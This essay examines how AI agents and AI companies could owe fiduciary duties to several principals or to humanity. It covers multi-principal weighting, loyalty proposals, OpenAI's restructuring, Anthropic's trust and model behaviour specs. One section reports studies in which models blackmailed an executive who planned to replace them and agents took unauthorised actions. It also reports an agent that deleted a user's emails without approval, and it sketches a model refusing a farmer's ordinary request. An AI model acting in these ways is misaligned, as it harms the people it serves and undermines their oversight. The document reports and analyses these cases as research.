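Harsanyi's assumption that people agree on probabilities is often false. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) works out what happens without it. The paper considers an agent that acts for several principals (the people whose interests guide it) who have different goals and different expectations about what will happen.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27, which is 90 per cent of 30. Both therefore prefer the second policy.

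A robot that gave Alice and Bob fixed weights could not follow that policy, because it would divide the cake the same way whatever the colour. It would give Alice the whole cake if her share of the total weight were above two-thirds, cut the cake in half if her share were between one-third and two-thirds, and give Bob the whole cake if her share were below one-third.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy, judged by each principal's own beliefs, has to change the weights as the agent observes the world. It multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability that this principal had given to what the agent has since observed. For two principals:

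new ratio of weights = (w₁/w₂) × (P₁/P₂)

Alice and Bob start with equal weights. If the cake is red, the new ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, so Alice has nine-tenths of the weight. That is above two-thirds, so she gets the whole cake. If she had been only 60 per cent sure of red and Bob 60 per cent sure of green, her share would have risen to just 60 per cent and the robot would have cut the cake in half. Both would have wanted this too, because betting the whole cake would have given each an expected 18 instead of 20.

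The agent adjusts how much each principal's interests count using the same arithmetic as Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising beliefs in light of evidence. It also has to use each principal's own beliefs when it estimates how well an action would serve that principal. If the principals share the same beliefs, the ratio between their weights never changes, which gives Harsanyi's fixed weights.

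The proof assumes that the principals know the agent's policy and one another's beliefs, and still disagree after taking these into account. It does not determine the starting weights, which the principals would have to negotiate. Critch and Russell also leave for later work cases in which the principals keep some control over the system after building it. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple agent with shifting weights and studied its behaviour in a simple environment in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

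### Whether a trustee could accept shifting weights

Suppose the mother's husband thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that share prices will rise, her daughter thinks there is a 90 per cent chance, and prices rise. A trustee who followed the formula would from then on give the daughter's interests nine times the weight of the husband's, even though he needs as much to live on as before. The trustee could not do this on her own authority, because his right to income comes from the will and does not depend on his skill at forecasting.

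The family could agree to such an arrangement if everyone were an adult and understood it. Investors accept similar terms when they buy claims that pay more if their forecasts are correct. But unborn grandchildren have no forecasts, so a court approving the arrangement for them would have to rely on its own view of the probabilities.

A trustee who relied on her own view would also find a flaw in the cake policy, because both principals expect to gain from it but cannot both be right about the colour.

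| Policy | What Alice expects for herself | What Bob expects for himself | Their combined expectation if both use the same probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Give it all to whoever was right | 27 | 27 | 30 |

The last column is the same whatever probability the trustee uses, because exactly one person gets a whole cake worth 30. At least one beneficiary can therefore expect 15 or less, whereas half the cake would have been worth 20. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity", since people agree on the policy only because they disagree about the facts. A trustee with a duty of care would have good reason to refuse the policy, even if both beneficiaries were enthusiastic about it.

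Critch and Russell can defend the bet in cases where the alternative is worse. Critch's main motive was to prevent an arms race in which rival countries build separate AI systems too quickly to make them safe. If two governments will share a system only on terms that each expects to gain from, the loss from the bet may be worth accepting to avoid that race. Governments can also hire experts and negotiate limits on what they might lose.

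The formula is much harder to defend for a whole population. Democracies do not take votes away from citizens who make bad predictions, but under the formula modest disagreements can add up to a very large difference in weight. If one group gives each of ten independent events a 60 per cent chance, another gives each 40 per cent, and all ten happen, weights that started equal end up at about 58 to 1 in the first group's favour. The people who were wrong about a disease or a flood may be the ones who most need help, and they may have been wrong because nobody gave them good information.

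A system could instead use the best available evidence and keep everyone's weight fixed. This is closer to what a trustee does, since she takes advice about the market but does not let it change who her beneficiaries are. Some principals would then expect to do worse than under the shifting weights, and someone would have to decide which evidence was best.

### Loyalty to the user

Most legal proposals for AI fiduciaries start with a simpler conflict, between a user and the company that supplies the system. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) argues that an AI assistant should put its user's interests first, as a lawyer does for a client. It proposes that designers remove clear conflicts of interest, such as commissions on recommendations, and disclose any that remain. Users or auditors should be able to see the system's objectives, and users should preferably be able to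 adjust how it weighs price against speed or privacy. The company should also earn its money from people using the assistant, for instance through subscriptions, and not from what the assistant recommends.

Putting the user first can harm other people. Stuart Russell gives the example of a man who has accidentally scheduled his twentieth-anniversary dinner with his wife for the same night as a dinner with a visiting secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a loyal assistant would reflect the user's own manners and values, and a decent user would not want the plane delayed. Advanced assistants could let users set how much weight other people receive, above a required minimum, or could learn that weight from users' decisions, within hard ethical limits.

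How well that answer works depends on the minimum weight the system lets a user give the other passengers. A selfish user would choose that minimum, so someone else has to set it. Aguirre and colleagues accept that bad actors would use loyal assistants for bad ends, and expect new laws and social norms to develop in response. They also say that systems could be loyal to a group, a nation or humanity, but that the label would fit "less well" because people's preferences are hard to combine.

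*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, places the duty on the companies that develop and deploy agents, because software has no legal personality and no assets to pay a judgment. The companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and could not materially harm users by steering them towards the companies' own products. They could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial transactions.

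Amazon's shopping agents can buy goods from competing websites, but the company also gains from keeping customers in its app and from its relationships with advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that shoppers are not told how the agents weigh Amazon's products against the alternatives. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would stop agents from benefiting their providers at users' expense. The bill was still a discussion draft when the brief came out in August.

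The brief's duty is deliberately narrow, applying only while an agent acts with a user's authority. It would begin in sectors such as healthcare and finance, where professionals already have duties to patients and clients. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would apply a similar standard to conversational systems because companies design them to seem like trusted advisers. A fiduciary system would put the user's well-being above keeping the conversation going, and would sometimes refuse a request. Erickson lists harm to others as one consideration that might justify a refusal, but does not say how much it should count.

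These proposals would stop much of the self-dealing that worries their supporters. In trust law terms, they address loyalty but do little to address impartiality. But a company that owes loyalty to each of its users will owe it to people who want incompatible things. Suppose a thousand users ask their agents for tickets to a concert that has a hundred left. The company doesn't benefit from any particular user getting a ticket, but the order in which its servers send the requests will determine who does.

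### Agents with several principals

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a sale in which the buyer and the seller both use agents from the same company. If the buyer would pay up to £900 and the seller would accept £700, their interests conflict over how to divide the £200 difference. A human broker would need informed consent from both sides to represent them. The company could run two separate agents that share no information. That would protect each side's confidences, but the company would still have designed both negotiators, and a customer with a more expensive subscription might get a better one.

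Kolt argues that developers should not aim for "single-minded loyalty" to one user. An agent told to make $1 million on a retail website might please its user while charging some customers unfairly or buying goods that badly damage the environment. Kolt notes that the law already allows one agent to act for several principals and requires trustees to be impartial. But Schwarcz, whom he cites, complained that agency law covers duties to one principal more fully than conflicts among several. The traditional solution is consent, but no company could get specific, informed consent from millions of people every time their interests conflicted.

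Kolt leaves open whose interests an agent should serve and whether it should serve a purpose instead. This is a serious gap, because an agent that may weigh everyone's interests gives its developer an easy excuse. If the agent books a more expensive hotel that pays the developer a commission, the developer could say that the hotel treats its staff better. Easterbrook and Fischel made the same objection to directors who serve two masters. The best response is probably to separate two duties, as trust law does. A strict duty would forbid the developer to profit from the choice of hotel, and a more flexible one would govern how far the agent may consider the staff.

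*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) gives a more specific procedure for building such a system. The designer should first establish the context in which it will operate, then identify its principals and assess their best interests. If there are several principals, the designer has to combine their interests before training the system to be loyal to the result. Making this a separate step makes it harder to overlook, and Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that choosing how to combine the interests is an ethical decision.

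Benthall and Shekman warn that people may misrepresent what they want. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which is related to Arrow's, covers voting rules that pick one winner from people's rankings. Under any such rule, somebody can sometimes do better by voting insincerely, unless the rule allows only two outcomes or lets one voter decide everything. People can also gain by misreporting scores. If the third person in the first table claimed that B was worth 10 to her instead of 6, B's total would rise to 22 and beat A's 21. Benthall and Shekman therefore suggest assessing people's interests in a separate step from combining them, instead of letting the system learn continuously from its users' behaviour.

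They also discuss approval voting, in which people mark every option they would accept, and methods that leave some pairs of options unranked. Leaving A and B unranked accurately reflects that there are good arguments for each. But the system, like the mother's trustee, still has to act, so leaving them unranked is useful mainly if the system then passes the decision to people with the authority to make it.

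For the remaining conflicts, Benthall and Shekman rely on the duty of impartiality and use the purpose of the relationship to guide how much each class of users should count. The law can sometimes supply a common standard, as the prudent investor rule does for trustees and *Cowan* did for pension funds. No comparable standard exists for a system that decides which patient gets the earlier appointment.

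The duty of impartiality would leave such a system about as much discretion as it left the pension trustees in *Edge*, and it would have the same weakness when one group loses every time. An AI system might make a million small decisions a day, so a slight bias that nobody would notice in a single case could move a great deal from one group to another. But software has an advantage over a board of trustees here because, as Kolt notes, developers can design agents to keep detailed records automatically. A regulator could use those records to check a whole series of decisions, not just the latest one.

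### Principles that people could accept

Another approach is to look for fair principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs would endorse after reflection. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) argues that theorists should look for such principles rather than try to find the true moral ones.

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), apply this to two popular goals for AI developers, which are that a system should do what its user intends and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both are incomplete when several parties are involved. The concert agents could be helpful and honest to all thousand users without anyone having decided who should get the tickets. They also think both goals are justified in the wrong way, because developers need to be able to justify a system to the people it affects. They propose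 aligning systems with principles that come from a fair process.

This is close to Criddle and Fox-Decent's view that a state must be able to justify its actions to everyone under its power. On this view, the third person in the first table is entitled to a reason for getting 1 when she could have had 6. The higher total is a reason, but she may not find it a good one. She would have less cause to complain if she had helped choose the principle before knowing which of the three people she would be.

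A fair process may still need aggregation, because the participants may disagree and have to vote. The village's votes could be circular over three principles just as easily as over a clinic, a school and a bridge. But people often accept a decision they dislike if they think the procedure was fair, so it may be easier to agree on a procedure than on each result. The organisers would still have to decide who takes part, and future generations could not be included.

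### Tests of models with conflicting instructions

Researchers have begun to test what models do when the people they serve want different things, but mostly where one party is supposed to outrank another. *IHEval* (Zhang et al., 2025) tested whether language models follow a fixed order of authority: the developer's instructions first, then the user's, then earlier parts of the conversation, and last any text a tool returns, such as a web page written by a stranger. Its 3,538 examples cover nine tasks, and some contain conflicting instructions.

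All the models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the figure is weak evidence of current performance. The test is also limited as a measure of impartiality because it counts an answer as correct if the model obeys the higher-ranked party, much as a trustee follows a will that puts the husband first. That rule can't settle a conflict between two users with equal authority.

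*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested sixteen models from several developers in a harsher conflict inside a fictional company. Each model controlled a company email account and had instructions to promote American interests. It then read emails showing that the company was changing its strategy, that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

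The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goal, so these rates do not estimate how often agents blackmail people in ordinary use. They do show that an instruction to serve one set of interests could lead a model to treat someone whose interests were not in that set very badly. A model that refused to blackmail anyone would have passed the test, but it might still have divided benefits unfairly among the people it was meant to serve.

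Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report from August 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases (about 16 per cent), including attempts to deceive real people. They also describe a security researcher at Meta whose agent deleted her emails in February 2026, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. She was the only principal, and her instruction was clear. An agent that cannot reliably follow such an instruction is not ready to act for a large group, and even if it followed every instruction perfectly, it could still favour some members over others.

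None of these experiments measured loyalty to humanity. A test of impartiality would need several principals of equal standing and a benefit they could not all have. Researchers could swap the principals' names, nationalities and subscription levels to see whether the division changed, and repeat the choice thousands of times to see whether the same people kept losing. Such a test could detect favouritism, but two models could both pass it while consistently choosing different options.

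## Organizations that name humanity as beneficiary, 2018 to 2026

The companies that build these models have also made promises about whom they serve. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 Charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone. It defined AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

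### What the Charter promised

In the Charter's next sentence, OpenAI said it expected to need a great deal of money and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise the benefit to everyone else. In trust law terms, this is a promise of loyalty. An unusual clause also puts the mission ahead of the company. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the rival succeeding within two years.

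The Charter gives much less guidance on impartiality. Suppose OpenAI has spare computing power and could either give ten million people free access to a chatbot or lend the capacity to malaria researchers. The Charter rules out uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, but neither option does. It doesn't tell OpenAI which group to favor, whereas the mother's will at least told her trustee who should get the income.

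The fiduciary sentence alone probably gives nobody a right to sue. OpenAI did not transfer property to a trustee by publishing it, and OpenAI describes the Charter as a reflection of its strategy. The enforceable duty comes from nonprofit law. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and its directors must pursue its charitable purpose with loyalty and care, so they have a purpose mandate, like the trustees of a charity for the poor.

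The state's attorney general represents the people an organization's purpose is meant to help. For OpenAI, they are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware has about a million residents, so almost none of the beneficiaries can vote in the attorney general's election.

### Who controls OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. The nonprofit kept control, and investors' returns were capped. In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. *An Open Letter*, from the campaign group Not For Private Gain, argued that this would breach the directors' duty to the public.

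OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that the nonprofit would control the new company and own a large part of it, which would give the nonprofit more resources for its charitable work.

The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds Class N shares that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up these shares.

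The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on several conditions. The company must have the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security, its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one other director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

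The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also sets out the directors' duties to the nonprofit, to its mission and to its "public beneficiaries". Endicott, Miller and Gold, and Criddle and Fox-Decent treat these as competing accounts of what an official serves. The agreement includes all three without ranking them, but its instruction that directors act in support of the mission suggests that the mission comes first.

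The California agreement also shows that an enforcer has its own constituency. The attorney general signed it on behalf of the people of California. It mentions jobs and tax revenue in the state, requires both headquarters to stay there unless the mission or the directors' duties demand otherwise, and entitles him to 21 days' notice before either leaves. A farmer in Kenya is equally a beneficiary of OpenAI's mission, but gains nothing from keeping the headquarters in California. The attorney general is in much the same position as Assemblywoman X, who had a duty to the whole state but answered to one district.

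The attorney general gets the same 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, but he does not get a veto. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Most of the nonprofit's directors could still sit on the company's board as well, so they would often be supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that the Foundation had made progress with its philanthropy. But the group saw early signs that the Foundation was not overseeing the company as the agreements intended and might lack the staff to do so. It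 acknowledged that much of the relevant information was not public.

OpenAI's wording has become weaker. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that the company had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit both the fiduciary sentence and the promise to stop competing, according to Demystify's blog post *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*.

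But the old Charter was still online in June 2026, and both attorneys general had obtained OpenAI's commitment to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. They could therefore argue that OpenAI is still bound by promises missing from the newer document. The agreement with California gives the Charter more legal weight than it had in 2018, although changing the Charter is not on the list of events that require 21 days' notice.

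### Shareholders and the mission

The restructuring also changed how the nonprofit shares in OpenAI's profits. Under the 2019 arrangement, investors had first claim on profits, up to a cap of more than $250 billion, and the nonprofit had a claim to the rest. The nonprofit now owns about 26 per cent of the company, and the other shareholders' returns have no cap.

The table shows the nonprofit's share of the profits OpenAI might eventually distribute, assuming that the old cap had stayed at exactly $250 billion and that the nonprofit's stake stays at 26 per cent.

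| Total profits distributed | Nonprofit's share under the old cap | Nonprofit's share at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $52 billion |
| $338 billion | $88 billion | about $88 billion |
| $1 trillion | $750 billion | $260 billion |

The nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI is as successful as its founders hoped. The founders had worried most about the second case, in which AGI produces enormous wealth and a few people own it.

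OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). At that valuation, the Foundation's stake is worth about $222 billion. If delaying a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $22 billion that it could have spent on medical research, for example. The safety committee is not allowed to consider the shareholders' loss. It is less clear whether the committee may count the lost research as harm to the mission, which would allow the fall in the company's value to affect its decision indirectly.

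An opinion article in Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's articles do not define "safety and security decisions", and urged the American securities regulator to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until the company disclosed more about its governance. The definition matters because some decisions are hard to classify. Halting a model that could help someone build a weapon is clearly a safety decision, but a design that keeps lonely people talking to a chatbot for hours might be either a safety decision or an ordinary commercial one in which the directors can weigh the extra revenue.

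Even a decision based only on safety can help some beneficiaries and harm others. A model that finds software flaws could help hospitals repair their systems and help criminals attack them. The directors must ignore the profits from releasing it, but the mission does not determine how much risk one hospital should bear for another's benefit.

Outside safety, a member of the public has little recourse. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the public benefit. Shareholders may sue on the company's behalf to enforce the duty to balance, but they need at least 2 per cent of the shares, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's June valuation. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, so a listing would let many more investors enforce the duty.

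### Musk v OpenAI

The only trial so far about OpenAI's original promises arose from a complaint by Elon Musk, a co-founder who donated about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), the court dismissed three claims he had brought for the nonprofit's benefit, because he had no standing to act for it. His remaining claims rested on his own position as a donor. In the main one, breach of charitable trust, he accused OpenAI of turning a charity into a closed, profit-making business.

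Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025. She called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting without a binding contract.

In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk's case against OpenAI go to trial. Her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* explains who may enforce a charitable trust in California. Until 1964 only the attorney general could do so. That year the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, but not to the general public, whose lawsuits might harass charities. In a 2005 case, a court allowed a donor to sue the University of California, Los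 Angeles, which had taken money for a professorship in heart and lung surgery but had not appointed anyone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk had standing on the same basis, although he had given much of the money through intermediary funds.

Musk also had to show that his gifts had a specific purpose, because a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a trust. He said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and would be open source, meaning that it would share its technology freely. The judge left it to the trial to determine whether he had set those conditions.

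Musk was therefore defending his own terms, which might not suit humanity. OpenAI had predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. If releasing a model would put millions of people at risk, a donor's demand for openness would conflict with the beneficiaries' interests. A trustee normally follows the settlor's terms, but Musk was one of several founders and many donors, who did not all want the same thing.

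The case also raised a question of loyalty. In 2017 Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote privately, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. These notes are fairly strong evidence that Brockman was considering his own wealth, but the court never ruled on whether he had breached a duty.

Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of evidence, an advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed both claims. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years, so Musk could not rely on a breach he knew or should have known about before August 2021. He had asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Brockman and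 the chief executive, Sam Altman, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult. To win, Musk would have to overturn the finding about timing, and a court would then have to decide whether a trust existed and whether OpenAI breached it.

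A time limit is reasonable for a donor who follows the news about his own gift, but less so for the beneficiaries, many of whom had never heard of OpenAI in 2021 and some of whom were not yet born. English law gives the mother's children longer, because their time to sue her trustee starts only when their father dies and their own interest begins. Humanity's interest has no such date, and only the attorneys general can act for it. In the 2025 agreement, California's attorney general expressly kept all his rights.

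### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation rather than a charity. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. In September 2023 it described a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds Class T shares that let it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, planned to reach a majority within four years.

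Anthropic set up its trust as a purpose trust under Delaware law, so the trustees serve a purpose, the same one as the company's, rather than a class of people. They must use their powers so that Anthropic balances its shareholders' financial interests against its public benefit and the interests of people it affects. The trustees choose directors and receive notice of some major decisions, but the directors run the company and strike that balance.

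Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who worked on the trust, explained in 2023 that the company could enforce it, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. Shareholders are an odd choice of enforcer, because the trust exists partly to stop investors' interests from prevailing, and an investor is more likely to complain that the trustees have done too much for humanity than too little. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard in case the experimental arrangement worked badly.

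OpenAI's Foundation is better protected from shareholders than Anthropic's trustees are, because shareholders cannot take away its Class N shares. It also answers to two public officials. But the Foundation owns a quarter of the company it is supposed to restrain, which gives it a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees do not have. A stronger arrangement would combine trustees who have nothing to gain with an outside enforcer who is not an investor.

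### Whose instructions the models follow

Both companies also publish principles for how their models should behave. These principles matter more day to day than the corporate charters, because the models handle millions of conflicts that no director will see.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should follow and on whose behalf it should act. The principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build products with Claude) and the users of those products. Anthropic generally gets the most trust and users the least, but the order is not strict. An operator can limit what Claude does for users but cannot turn it against them. For instance, Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, so they can look elsewhere.

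Claude should consider other people's interests, but it does not represent them. If a landlord uses Claude to negotiate the rent, it should be honest and considerate towards the tenant but not bargain on her behalf. For wider harms, the constitution lists factors such as how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented, but it does not assign weights to these factors. A few prohibitions are absolute, including one on helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power over society.

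The constitution deals briefly with users who share an agent. One might have authority over a project's design and another over its budget, and Claude should follow each in her own area, as an employee would. This works where somebody has divided the authority in advance, but not where two users have equal authority over the same budget.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec set out a chain of command. OpenAI's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, then defaults that developers and users can change. The model should not follow instructions it finds in a web page or document unless someone with authority tells it to. Bystanders' main protection is OpenAI's rules against serious harm, which neither developers nor users can override.

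Neither document makes humanity a principal, and the Model Spec comes close to ruling this out. Although OpenAI's Charter declares a primary duty to humanity, the Model Spec says the company's models should not act directly to benefit humanity unless someone instructs them to. They should only keep that goal in mind when interpreting the Spec's principles.

This is less inconsistent than it looks, because humanity cannot issue instructions, and a model acting as humanity's agent would have to rely on its own theory of what humanity wants. It might refuse to help a farmer clear land on the grounds that people in 2100 will need the forest more. Jackson feared this sort of power in a politician who claims to speak for the people, and a model that thousands of businesses use could do more damage by making the same mistake.

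That danger was the subject of a public argument in November 2026. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Altman argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Keeping humans in charge still leaves open which humans should decide. Both sets of principles give the developer the most authority, so for now a private company ranks the claims of people who did not choose it.

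### Four questions about each promise

A beneficiary of the mother's trust can find out who set its terms, who decides between her and the other beneficiaries, whether she can complain, and what a court might do if she does. The table applies the same questions to the companies' promises.

| Arrangement | Who set the terms | Who ranks conflicting claims | Who may go to court | What could follow |
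|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Charter's fiduciary sentence, taken alone | OpenAI | OpenAI | Probably nobody | Public criticism |
| OpenAI's nonprofit and the 2025 agreements | The founders, then OpenAI and two attorneys general | The company's directors, subject to the nonprofit's safety committee | The attorneys general, and perhaps a donor who attached terms | An order to keep to the mission or the agreement |
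| Either company as a public benefit corporation | Its founders and shareholders, under Delaware law | The directors | Shareholders with a large enough holding | A judgment on the company's behalf |
| Anthropic's trust | Anthropic | The directors, whom the trustees increasingly choose | The company and qualifying shareholders | Enforcement of the trust, unless shareholders rewrite it |
| Principles for model behaviour | The developer | The model, in the order the developer sets | Nobody, on the strength of the principles alone | The developer may retrain the model |

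If a model injures someone, that person may still have an ordinary claim for negligence or under consumer law, as the tenant would if Claude defrauded her. She would sue as a victim and would not need to be a beneficiary.

The promises are easiest to enforce where they resemble the rule against self-dealing. If the minutes showed that OpenAI's directors had released a risky model to raise the share price before a listing, an attorney general could prove a breach of the safety rule without deciding what humanity wanted. It would be much harder to show that OpenAI was wrong to give its spare computing power to ten million chatbot users instead of malaria researchers. The directors could say they had considered both groups, and no document they have signed would contradict them.
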